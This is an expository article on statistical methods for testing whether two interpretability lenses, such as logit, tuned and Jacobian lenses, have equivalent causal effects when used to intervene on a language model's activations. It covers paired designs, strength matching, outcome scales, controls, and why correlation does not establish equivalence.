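# Testing whether two interpretability lenses have the same causal effect on a language model

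## Lenses, interventions and the question of equivalence

An interpretability lens is a fixed map that turns an activation from the middle of a language model, a long vector of numbers, into scores over the words the model can produce. Researchers use lenses to inspect what a model is computing before it answers. A lens also assigns a vector to each word, and a researcher can add that vector to an activation, or remove it, and see whether the answer changes. Some lenses take a lot of computation to produce, and versions that take less are available. Testing whether such a version can replace the original means comparing both the words the two lenses produce and the effects of their vectors, because two lenses may produce the same list of words while their vectors change the model's output by different amounts. To establish that the effects are equivalent, a researcher has to show that the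 difference between them is small enough to ignore.

### From activation to probability

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. Every layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) studied Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model with 34 layers and 2,560 entries in each vector. We write $h_\ell$ for the vector at one position after layer $\ell$.

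After the last layer the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row $u_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The result is one score $z_w$ per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, $p(w) = e^{z_w} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of that,

$$\log p(w) = z_w - \log \sum_v e^{z_v},$$

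and its unit is the nat. A probability of 0.5 is −0.69 nats and a probability of 0.01 is −4.61. Equal steps in nats are equal ratios of probability: going from 1% to 2% is a gain of 0.69 nats, and so is going from 40% to 80%. This gives prompts with very different starting points a common scale. The second term in the formula also has a practical consequence. A token's log-probability can fall while its own score stays put, simply because some other token's score went up.

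### Three lenses

The logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier vector, unchanged:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

*J-Space*, an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes this as finding the token the model would produce if every later layer contributed no further update. The later layers do contribute, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that a middle layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, while only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$.

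The tuned lens corrects for this with a trained map at each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes the usual training method, which goes back to Belrose and colleagues. The method initialises the map to the identity, then trains it to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

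The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July. They object that the tuned lens learns what correlates with the final output, so that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step its readout tends to jump ahead to the answer. Their lens uses derivatives instead. A small change to the vector at position $t$ travels up through the remaining layers and alters the final vector there and at later positions $t'$. To first order, the alteration is the small change multiplied by a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian. On any single prompt this matrix mixes the model's general tendency to produce a word with the particular use that the prompt makes of it. Averaging keeps the general part:

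$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

The default lens of Gurnee and colleagues averages over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each.

The second formula becomes exactly the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, confirms this in code, where the two readouts differed by zero. The tuned lens also reduces to the logit lens when $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$. So all three lenses multiply the activation by some matrix $M_\ell$, may add an offset, and pass the result to the model's own output step.

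The common form also shows where a lens direction comes from. Leaving the normalisation aside, which mostly rescales the result by a factor that depends on the activation, the score of token $w$ is

$$u_w^\top (M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) = (M_\ell^\top u_w)^\top h_\ell + u_w^\top b_\ell.$$

The score therefore depends on the activation only through its inner product with the vector $M_\ell^\top u_w$, which is the lens direction for $w$.

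| Lens | Matrix $M_\ell$ | How one obtains it | Direction for token $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $I$ | no fitting | $u_w$ |
| Tuned | $A_\ell$, with offset $b_\ell$ | training to match the final output | $A_\ell^\top u_w$ |
| Jacobian | $J_\ell$ | averaging derivatives over prompts | $J_\ell^\top u_w$ |

For example, suppose that activations have two entries, that $u_w = (1, 0)$, and that the later layers, on average, swap the two entries of their input. Then $J_\ell^\top u_w = (0, 1)$. For the activation $h_\ell = (0.1, 2)$, the logit lens gives $w$ a score of 0.1 and the J-lens gives it 2. To make the model produce $w$, one would add to the first entry if using the logit lens and to the second if using the J-lens.

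### Reading and intervening

When we read with a lens, we compute the scores and look at the top of the list, without changing the model's run. When we intervene, we change $h_\ell$ during the forward pass, let the remaining layers run on the changed vector, and compare the output with that of the untouched run.

A readout does not show that the model uses the information. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats its J-lens readouts as descriptive for this reason. Zahedi and colleagues give a clear example in Gemma, which has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Across such questions, they could read the intermediate place both at the city's token and at the position where the answer appears, but their edits indicated that the model uses it only at the city's token.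 Exchanging Texas for California at the Dallas token changed the answer from Austin, at 92% probability, to Sacramento, at 89%.

Lenses with different readouts can also have similar directions. The offset $b_\ell$ of a tuned lens changes its scores but not its directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this offset accounts for nearly all of the disagreement between the tuned and logit lenses' readouts, while their directions were closely aligned. Comparing two lenses' word lists is therefore a poor way to judge whether the lenses are interchangeable for interventions.

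Gurnee and colleagues define two main interventions. The simpler one adds a direction, written $v_w$ for token $w$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_w.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the activation away from the word. Another intervention, ablation, removes the component of $h$ along $v_w$.

The length of the direction matters here, and it can differ between lenses because of implementation details. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the reference code for the J-lens sums over later positions, where the published formula takes an average. For sequences of equal length, with every pair of positions weighted equally, this multiplies $J_\ell$ by a constant. Normalisation removes the constant from a readout, but it remains in $\alpha v_w$, so two versions of essentially the same lens could have quite different effects at the same $\alpha$. Zahedi and colleagues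 avoid the problem by scaling each direction to unit length and setting the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length.

The second intervention swaps one concept for another and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Take a source token $s$ and a target token $t$, and place their directions side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$. The coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, state how much of each direction goes into the best reconstruction of $h$ from the two. The swap exchanges the two coordinates and writes the result back:

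$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c) = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s),$$

where $\sigma$ is the exchange, to which one can also apply a strength factor. The right-hand form follows by multiplying out, and it shows that the activation moves only along the difference between the two directions.

The swap uses the pseudoinverse because lens directions overlap. Suppose, again as an invented example, that $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (2, 0, 5)$. The inner product of $h$ with $v_t$ is 1.2, but this comes entirely from the overlap between $v_t$ and $v_s$. The pseudoinverse gives the coordinates $c = (2, 0)$, with zero for the target. Swapping them changes the activation to $(1.2, 1.6, 5)$ and leaves the third entry the same. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but when the researchers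 swapped the Soccer direction for the Rugby direction, it answered "Rugby".

Papers use "swap" for different operations. The swap in *MicroLens* removes the activation's component along the old word and adds a multiple of that amount along the new word, but leaves in place any component the activation already had along the new word. A comparison of two lenses has to use the same operation for both, or an effect of the formula will be mistaken for a difference between the lenses.

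### Why anyone would substitute one lens for another

The usual reason is the amount of computation. For each prompt, fitting a J-lens takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass (which computes derivatives) for each entry in the residual stream. Gemma-3-4B-it has 2,560 entries, so without batching, 1,000 prompts would take 2.56 million backward passes and 25 prompts would take 64,000.

Many published lenses therefore rest on fewer prompts. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on Hugging Face, offers J-lenses for eight models, each fitted on 25 prompts, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fits its lens on 24 texts. Some evidence supports using fewer prompts. Gurnee and colleagues report that a J-lens fitted on as few as 10 prompts outperforms the logit and tuned lenses, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) finds that the geometry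 of lens directions across layers looks much the same with 100 prompts as with 1,000. But a J-lens can outperform those weaker lenses without matching one fitted on the full set of prompts, and lenses with similar geometry may still have different causal effects.

Random probes also reduce computation. Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, draws a random vector $c$ at the output, obtains $J_\ell^\top c$ from a single backward pass, and averages the products $(J_\ell^\top c)\,c^\top$. Because $c\,c^\top$ averages to the identity, the estimate converges on $J_\ell^\top$. Mosafer uses eight such vectors per prompt in place of hundreds or thousands of exact passes, but this makes the estimate noisy. For a fixed matrix of width $d$ and $N$ independent probes, the random error in a direction is about $\sqrt{d/N}$ times the direction's length, at least for a token whose $u_w$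 has no special orientation. *jspace-lenses*, a release for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has a width of 4,096 and uses 32 probes on each of 1,000 prompts. If each prompt had one fresh set of probes, the error would be roughly a third of the direction's length. It is hard to tell from the geometry alone whether an error of that size alters the model's output much, since the model may be largely insensitive to the directions in which the error points.

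The question of equivalence also arises with quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. A laboratory short of memory might fit a lens on the 4-bit version of a model and want to use it on the original. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) avoids reusing a lens in this way by refitting it for every precision tested, but any change in the results then reflects changes in both the model and the lens. In Mosafer's checks, half-precision runs stayed within the variation between random seeds and 4-bit runs did not, so reusing a lens is probably safer at some precisions than at others.

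Researchers also reuse a base model's lens on its fine-tuned descendants. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* applies a lens fitted on the base version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, to three later training stages without refitting. Using one lens has the advantage of measuring every stage in the same way, but $J_\ell$ depends on every layer above $\ell$, and fine-tuning can change those layers. The text used to fit a lens also matters. In *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), J-lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text gave different top tokens on 64–100% of prompts for a Ministral model, compared with 1–10% for refits within one language.

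### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Finding no significant difference between a lens and its proposed substitute does not show that the two are equivalent. A significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the true difference were zero. An unsurprising result is compatible with a true difference of zero, but also with any other value that the data were too few or too noisy to exclude.

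Suppose that two lenses differ in their average effect by 0.05 nats, with a standard error of 0.20 (invented figures). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that the data do not rule out at the usual level, runs from about −0.34 to 0.44. The difference is not significant, but the interval includes 0.4 nats, which would mean that one lens multiplies the target's probability by a factor about 1.5 times the other's. Few people would call such lenses interchangeable. If the standard error were 0.01 instead, the interval would be 0.03 to 0.07 and the difference would be clearly significant, though it amounts to about 5% in probability, which hardly matters for many purposes. Using the usual test to judge equivalence would therefore mean accepting the first pair, about which little is known, and rejecting the second, which has been shown to be close. It would also make small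 experiments more likely to suggest equivalence, because a real difference is less likely to reach significance when there are fewer items.

Overlapping confidence intervals do not establish that two models are equivalent. Prosvirnin and colleagues point to such an overlap when they call two models "indistinguishable" in how well their internal readouts separate dangerous prompts from safe ones, with scores of 0.979 and 0.975 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Both intervals are narrow, so the models may well be equivalent on this measure for practical purposes, but intervals ten times as wide would also have overlapped. Establishing equivalence requires a limit, fixed beforehand, on how large a difference counts as negligible, and data precise enough to exclude anything larger. This limit is the equivalence margin, $\delta$. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the lenses differ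 by at least $\delta$ and requires the data to reject it, so a small or noisy experiment is inconclusive rather than falsely reassuring. Two lenses that pass are functionally equivalent, meaning that their average difference in causal effect lies inside the margin for the stated items, layers and intervention strengths.

The researcher first fixes the items, each consisting of a prompt, a target token and an intervention setting, and chooses the equivalence margin before seeing any results. Both lenses are then run on every item. Each run gives a log-probability effect, which is the target's log-probability with the intervention minus its log-probability without it. For each item, the paired difference $d$ is lens A's effect minus lens B's. Items that share a template or a concept tend to have correlated errors, so the researcher groups them into families and estimates the uncertainty of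 the average difference by resampling whole families. A sign-flip test then checks whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero, and two one-sided tests check whether it lies within the margin in both directions. The verdict depends on both results, because a difference can be real but negligible, and an experiment can fail to show either a difference or equivalence.

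## Measuring each lens's effect on the same items

Each item takes three runs of the model: one untouched, one with lens A's intervention and one with lens B's. If item $i$ has the prompt $x_i$ and the target token $y_i$, lens A's log-probability effect is

$$e_i^A = \log p(y_i \mid x_i, A) - \log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

and the same formula with B in place of A gives lens B's effect. The paired difference is then

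$$d_i = e_i^A - e_i^B = \log p(y_i \mid x_i, A) - \log p(y_i \mid x_i, B).$$

The log-probability from the untouched run appears in both effects, so it cancels in the paired difference $d_i$. In an invented example, the target has a log-probability of −4.0 nats in the untouched run, −1.0 under lens A and −1.3 under lens B. The effects are 3.0 and 2.7 nats, so $d_i$ is 0.3 nats, which makes the target about 1.35 times as probable under A as under B. If the untouched value were −9.0, both effects would be 5 nats larger and $d_i$ would be the same.

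The untouched run is still necessary, because nobody can tell from $d_i$ alone whether either lens did anything.

### What pairing gains

Effects vary a great deal from item to item, since some prompts are easy to push towards a new answer and others are not. When both lenses run on the same items, much of this variation is common to the two and disappears in the subtraction. If the effects have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$ across items, then

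$$\operatorname{Var}(d) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

With $n$ independent items (a later section covers items that are not independent), the standard error of the average difference is $\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(d)/n}$, where $d$ is the difference between the two lenses' effects on an item. Using a separate set of $n$ items for each lens would remove the covariance term from $\operatorname{Var}(d)$. When the two effects have equal standard deviations and correlation $\rho$ across items, testing both lenses on the same items multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ compared with using separate sets.

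Suppose both standard deviations are 2 nats and each lens is tested on 100 items. Separate sets give a standard error of 0.28 nats. Pairing reduces it to 0.20 if the correlation is 0.5 and to 0.063 if the correlation is 0.95. Separate sets would need 2,000 items per lens to reach 0.063. Pairing doesn't help when the correlation is zero, and it widens the interval when the correlation is negative.

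The gain is probably largest for two similar lenses, such as J-lenses fitted on different numbers of prompts, and may be smaller for lenses of different kinds. Zahedi and colleagues found that in Gemma-3-4B-it, the logit-lens and J-lens directions for the same word had an average cosine of 0.06 (nearly perpendicular) at layer 8 and 0.79 at layer 33.

### What to hold fixed

Both lenses need the same prompt, target token, layer, token positions, numerical precision and decoding. Otherwise part of $d_i$ comes from the setup.

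A difference of one layer can decide whether an intervention works. Zahedi and colleagues replaced the activation at "Russia" with the one from a prompt about Japan. Gemma output "Tokyo" when they did this at any layer up to 21, but "Moscow" from layer 22 on, because by then the activations at later tokens already contained the information. Running each lens at its own best layer therefore compares two combinations of lens and layer rather than the lenses alone. It also favours whichever lens had more layers to choose from, unless the researcher picks the layer on separate items.

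Token positions matter just as much. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, and used J-lens directions to change what the model reported seeing. Adding the "cat" direction at the image positions of a dog photo changed the answer to "cat", but adding it at the text of the question changed none of the answers.

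Numerical precision affects both the baseline and the intervention. If lens A were tested in 16-bit arithmetic and lens B in 8-bit, their runs without an intervention would differ, and the baseline would no longer cancel out of the comparison. Rounding can also alter a small change added to a large activation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, therefore measured each change after rounding and counted its length as matched only if it was within 0.1% of the intended value.

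When the target comes straight after the prompt, the researcher can read its log-probability from the model's output without generating text or adjusting the temperature. If the target comes later, the two lenses may lead the model to write different words before it, and those words also affect the target's probability. The researcher can avoid this by feeding the model the same text between the prompt and the target in every run.

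### How to match the strength

A lens supplies a direction, but the researcher must choose how far to shift the model's activations along it. Researchers usually make these shifts comparable between lenses in one of three ways.

The simplest option is to use the same coefficient $\alpha$ for both lenses. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) rejects this for comparisons between methods because $\alpha$ needs separate tuning for each method and model. It compares methods by how far the activation moves instead. Using the same coefficient does make sense if the lens that needs less compute will be substituted into existing code with no other changes.

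Alternatively, the researcher can give both pushes the same length, usually a fraction of the activation's length. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, scale each direction to unit length and multiply it by the median length of the activations at that layer. Lee and colleagues use 0.2 times the average activation length at the positions they change. A swap has no coefficient for setting its length, because the activation's coordinates determine the size of the change. Multiplying all of a lens's directions by one constant doesn't change the swap described earlier, but two lenses can still produce swaps of different lengths, which the researcher can rescale to match.

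The third option is to make the pushes disturb the model's output equally. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the untouched output distribution to the changed one. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why this differs from equal length. For a small push of size $c$ along a unit vector $v$,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output is to small changes in each direction. If $v^\top F v$ is four times as large for one lens as for the other, pushes of equal length give four times the divergence, and the second lens needs a push twice as long to catch up.

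Matching edits by length rather than by disturbance can change the result of a comparison, as Zhang and colleagues showed with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of learned directions, each with a coefficient. They kept the directions fixed and computed the coefficients in two ways, with the autoencoder's encoder and with a least-squares refit. They then built an edit from each set of coefficients to move a model between "is" and "are", and measured how much the two edits' effects differed. On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the effects differed by an average of 0.181 logits (a logit is a token's score before the softmax) when the edits had equal total length, and by 0.021 when they had equal disturbance, measured by KL divergence. Of the 175 inputs where the encoder's edit switched the model's preference, the refit's edit failed to switch it on 11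 at equal length and on none at equal divergence.

Matching edits for equal divergence did not always give the closest agreement. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself" in a Gemma model, the gap was 0.047 with equal divergence and 0.012 when the researchers matched the edits' lengths separately at each token position. The sample is small and none of these edits came from a lens, so gaps between lenses may differ in size. The experiment still shows that a claim of equivalence is incomplete unless it states how the edits were matched.

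Matching the divergence on the test items also creates a problem for an equivalence test. If two interventions raise the target's probability and leave the relative odds of all other tokens unchanged, the divergence depends only on the target's new probability, so matching it forces $d_i$ to zero whichever lenses are used. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their calibration as a diagnostic of the remaining disagreement. Leaving the answer tokens out of the divergence weakens this dependence, but on 40 of the gender inputs it made the gap larger than with no rescaling. Luo and colleagues avoid the circularity by choosing $c$ on a separate set of neutral prompts, without using the behaviour they want to measure.

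Some items may not match at any strength. In one of Zhang and colleagues' harder comparisons, only 16 of 40 inputs matched. In general, the inputs that matched only after a wider search had larger gaps. Dropping the unmatched items would therefore make two lenses look more alike than they are.

When one lens is proposed as a substitute for another, a sensible main analysis makes their pushes equally long at each position, since the researcher can set the length without seeing any outputs. A second analysis that matches their divergence on neutral prompts helps to explain a difference. Suppose the substitute's direction is the exact direction plus a random error a third as long and at right angles to it, and the error has no effect on the model. At equal length, the substitute then pushes about 5% less far along the exact direction. If the effect is proportional to the push, an effect of 3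 nats falls short by about 0.15 nats. Matching the divergence would lengthen the push and remove the shortfall, which would indicate that the substitute needs a longer push but is otherwise sound.

### Which scale to measure on

Log-probability is one of several possible outcome measures, and the choice of measure can change which intervention has the larger effect. The table shows three changes in a target's probability on three scales. Log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

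| Change in the target | Probability | Log-probability (nats) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | +0.01 | +4.61 | +4.62 |
| 40% to 80% | +0.40 | +0.69 | +1.79 |
| 99% to 99.9999% | +0.01 | +0.01 | +9.22 |

The last row is an example that *Forbidden Facts* (2023) uses to argue for log-odds. The target's score has to rise by 9.22 to produce this change, yet the probability and log-probability barely move. This saturation can make two different lenses look equivalent. Because a probability cannot exceed one, a lens can raise the log-probability by at most $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$, which is about 0.01 nats if the target starts at 99%. Applying the lenses too strongly causes the same problem, because if both take the target above 99%, their effects will differ by at most about 0.01 nats, however much they differ at moderate strengths. A pilot run on other items can find a strength at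 which the more compute-intensive lens leaves most targets well below 100%.

Rare targets cause the opposite problem. Raising a token's probability from one in a hundred million to one in a million adds 4.6 nats to its log probability, though the model would almost never produce the token in either case. If 99 items have a difference of 0.02 nats and one such item has a difference of 4.6, the average is 0.066, more than three times the typical value. Setting a minimum baseline probability in advance excludes these items. Plain probability is insensitive to them, but it also misses real changes in low probabilities.

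The log-probability includes the softmax's normaliser, $\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$, so two lenses may raise the target's score equally and still differ in $d_i$ if one of them also raises the scores of many competitors. Murphy and Brostow remove the normaliser's effect because they want to compare their measurements with the geometry of the directions. They measure many words under many pushes, then subtract from each shift the average for its push and the average for its word. For functional equivalence it is better to leave the normaliser in, since a lens that promotes competitors makes the target less likely.

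A logit difference, the target's score minus that of a chosen alternative, also removes the normaliser, because it equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities. It suits a swap, where the old answer is a natural alternative. However, a fall in the alternative's score counts as much as a rise in the target's, and the result depends on which alternative the researcher picks. Changing scale can also change which parts of a model appear to matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used a ratio to measure how strongly edits to GPT-2 XL acted at the last token of a sentence's subject, and found it was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference.

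Success rates count how often the intervention produces the intended answer. They are easy to understand and adequate for detecting large differences. On questions about capitals, for example, Zahedi and colleagues' swaps succeeded for 73% of pairs with the J-lens and 2% with the logit lens at the same layer. But success rates discard too much information to judge equivalence. A target answer whose probability rises from 49% to 51% may count as a success, while one that rises from 1% to 40% does not. Lee and colleagues found that even random directions could push the target's score past the original answer's on images where the two scores started close together. Success rates are still a useful secondary outcome if the researcher also counts the items where only lens A succeeds and those where only lens B succeeds, since these can offset each other in the totals.

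On balance, log-probability is the best main outcome. It needs no chosen alternative, and $d_i$ has a direct meaning as a ratio of probabilities. It also extends to targets of several tokens, by adding up the log-probability of each token given the ones before it:

$$\log p(y_i \mid x_i, A) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p(y_{i,k} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,k-1},\, A).$$

A target with more tokens tends to have larger differences simply because it has more terms, and the researcher must also state whether the intervention continues while the model processes the target. Most studies avoid both issues by using single-token targets, since the standard J-lens has directions only for single tokens. Murphy and Brostow used only words that are one token in all five of their model families. This and some other filters left 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words. Results from these words apply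 to common short words and may not hold for names and technical terms.

### Changes to the rest of the output

Two lenses can raise the target equally while doing very different things to the other tokens. To measure this, remove the target from the vocabulary and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, $q(w) = p(w)/(1-p(y_i))$. The off-target change under lens A is the KL divergence between the untouched and changed versions,

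$$K_i^A = \sum_{w \neq y_i} q_i^0(w)\,\log\frac{q_i^0(w)}{q_i^A(w)},$$

where $q^0$ comes from the untouched run. Some off-target change is harmless. A push towards "Rugby" will probably raise "football" as well.

Two lenses can have equal values of $K_i^A$ and $K_i^B$ but change the output differently. For example, one might promote synonyms and the other punctuation. Computing the divergence between $q_i^A$ and $q_i^B$ directly will show this difference. It also helps to run both interventions on unrelated prompts, as Luo and colleagues do, because a direction can work well on the test items but disrupt ordinary text.

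For longer answers, the researcher can also check whether the intervention changed anything it should have left alone. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, after the intervention made the model identify the animal as a cat, it still gave the animal's correct colour in 11 of 12 cases. Bhalla and colleagues had a language model score each altered text for coherence, and found that interventions strong enough to work often made the text less coherent.

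### Negative and positive controls

Two lenses that both do nothing would easily pass an equivalence test, because the paired differences between their effects would be close to zero on every item. A bug that prevents the intervention from reaching the model would produce the same result.

When Zahedi and colleagues swapped words in antonym and translation questions, neither the logit lens nor the J-lens succeeded on more than 7% of pairs at its best layer. Judged by success rate on those questions alone, the two lenses would look nearly equivalent, although they differed greatly on capitals. Ablations can also mislead, because other parts of the model may make up for what the researcher removes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a result in which backup components restored about 70% of a lost contribution. Two ablations could therefore both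 look weak even though the model normally relies on what they remove.

The negative control is a random direction with the same length, layer and positions as the lens direction. Almost any disturbance changes the target's probability somewhat, so the lens's effect must clearly exceed the effects of many random directions. Luo and colleagues tested a steering vector against 320 random directions, matched for KL divergence on neutral prompts. The vector's average effect was 4.23 on their scale. None of the random directions reached that, but 5% exceeded 2.35, more than half of the vector's effect.

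Random directions are a lenient comparison because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to any given vector. Luo and colleagues also drew directions from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most, and the top 5% of those exceeded 3.84. A natural stricter control for a lens is the direction it assigns to an unrelated word. Researchers can also run the whole procedure with a random direction in place of lens B. If lens A then tests as equivalent to the random direction, the items are too weak or the margin is too wide to support any conclusion about lens B.

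The positive control is an intervention already known to work on the same kind of item. A good choice is copying the whole activation from a prompt that contains the desired concept. In Zahedi and colleagues' experiments, this succeeded for 80% of antonym pairs and 88% of translation pairs, so the activations contained the relevant information and the lens directions had failed to change it. If copying also fails, the fault probably lies in the items, the layer or the code.

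An equivalence test is worth running only if the positive control works and the more compute-intensive lens clearly outperforms the random directions. The size of that lens's effect later serves as a reference for setting the equivalence margin. If the positive control works but neither lens outperforms the random directions, the correct conclusion is that both lenses are ineffective on these items, even if their average difference is tiny.

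## Why correlation does not establish equivalence

Once both lenses have run on every item, an obvious way to compare them is to plot lens B's effects against lens A's and compute the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (e_i^A - \bar e^A)(e_i^B - \bar e^B)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i^A - \bar e^A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i^B - \bar e^B)^2}}.$$

The formula subtracts each lens's average effect and divides by its spread, so adding a constant to all of B's effects, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves $r$ the same. If B's effect is always 1.5 times A's, the correlation is exactly 1. But on an item where A's effect is 2 nats, B's is 3, and the target is 2.7 times as probable under B as under A. The correlation is also 1 if B's effect is always half a nat less than A's.

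Medical researchers faced the same problem when replacing an established instrument with a new one. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large and a small flow meter. The readings ranged from about 180 to 660 litres a minute and had a correlation of 0.94, yet the two meters could differ by nearly 80 litres a minute in either direction, which was too much for clinical use. A significance test of the correlation does not help either, because, as Bland and Altman remark, it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same quantity were unrelated. It would be just as surprising if two J-lenses fitted to one model on different numbers of prompts were unrelated.

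### The choice of items changes the correlation

A low correlation does not show that two lenses differ, because the correlation depends on how much the effects vary across the chosen items. Suppose that each lens's effect on an item is a shared part, with standard deviation $\sigma$ across items, plus an independent deviation with standard deviation $\tau$. Then

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}, \qquad \text{SD}(d) = \sqrt{2}\,\tau.$$

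Changing $\sigma$ changes the correlation but not the spread of the paired differences. If $\tau$ is 0.05 nats, the correlation is 0.999 when $\sigma$ is 2 nats and 0.5 when $\sigma$ is 0.05 nats. In both cases, if the deviations are roughly normal, about 95% of the differences lie within 0.14 nats of zero, so the lenses' effects are equally close.

Careful experiments may well produce a narrow range of effects, because items that share a template and start from similar baselines tend to have similar effects. Most of the remaining variation is then noise, which lowers the correlation even if the lenses agree. Pooling several intervention strengths does the opposite. Both lenses' effects grow with the strength, at least until they saturate, and this shared growth pushes the correlation towards 1 even if the lenses disagree at every strength. In Bland and Altman's comparison of meters, the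 correlation was 0.88 for people with readings below 500 and 0.90 for those above, but 0.94 overall. They point out that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well within each group than they do overall.

Two highly correlated effects can also differ substantially in nats. If both effects have a standard deviation of 2 nats and $r$ is 0.99, the earlier formula for $\operatorname{Var}(d)$ gives the differences a standard deviation of 0.28 nats. Even with no average difference, one item in twenty would differ by more than 0.55 nats, a factor of 1.7 in probability. A later section works through an example in which only the more closely correlated of two substitutes fails.

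### The concordance coefficient

Lin proposed a repair in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989), which measures how close the points lie to the line on which the two readings are equal, instead of to any straight line. Writing $\mu$ for an average effect, $\sigma$ for a standard deviation and $\sigma_{AB}$ for the covariance, the coefficient is

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + (\mu_A - \mu_B)^2}.$$

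Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, gives the usual decomposition, $\rho_c = r\,C_b$, where

$$C_b = \frac{2}{v + 1/v + u^2}, \qquad v = \frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_B}, \qquad u = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A \sigma_B}}.$$

The factor $C_b$ equals 1 only if the two lenses' effects have the same mean and standard deviation. If A's effects have a mean of 2 nats and a standard deviation of 1 nat, and B's are always 1.5 times as large, then $r$ is 1 but $\rho_c$ is 0.71. Differences in offset or scale lower the concordance coefficient but do not affect Pearson correlation.

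The concordance coefficient $\rho_c$ still depends on the range of effects, a problem that *The Total Deviation Index estimated by Tolerance Intervals* warns about for coefficients of this type. If the standard deviation of A's effects is 4 nats instead of 1, with the same mean, $\rho_c$ rises from 0.71 to 0.91, although B's effect is still 1.5 times A's on every item and the average difference is still 1 nat. For the nearly equal lenses with a correlation of 0.5, $\rho_c$ is also 0.5. No fixed cut-off, such as 0.95, corresponds to a fixed difference in nats, so the coefficient can't replace an equivalence margin.

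### Cosine similarity between directions

Comparing the directions themselves is tempting, because it requires no runs of the model. For unit vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$ the cosine is $c = v_A^\top v_B$, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. What it implies about effects depends on $g$, the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to the activation on the item in question. A small push of length $a$ along a unit vector $v$ changes the log-probability by about $a\,g^\top v$. Since $|v_A - v_B|^2 = 2 - 2c$, the difference between the two effects satisfies, to first order,

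$$|e^A - e^B| \approx a\,|g^\top(v_A - v_B)| \le a\,|g|\sqrt{2 - 2c}.$$

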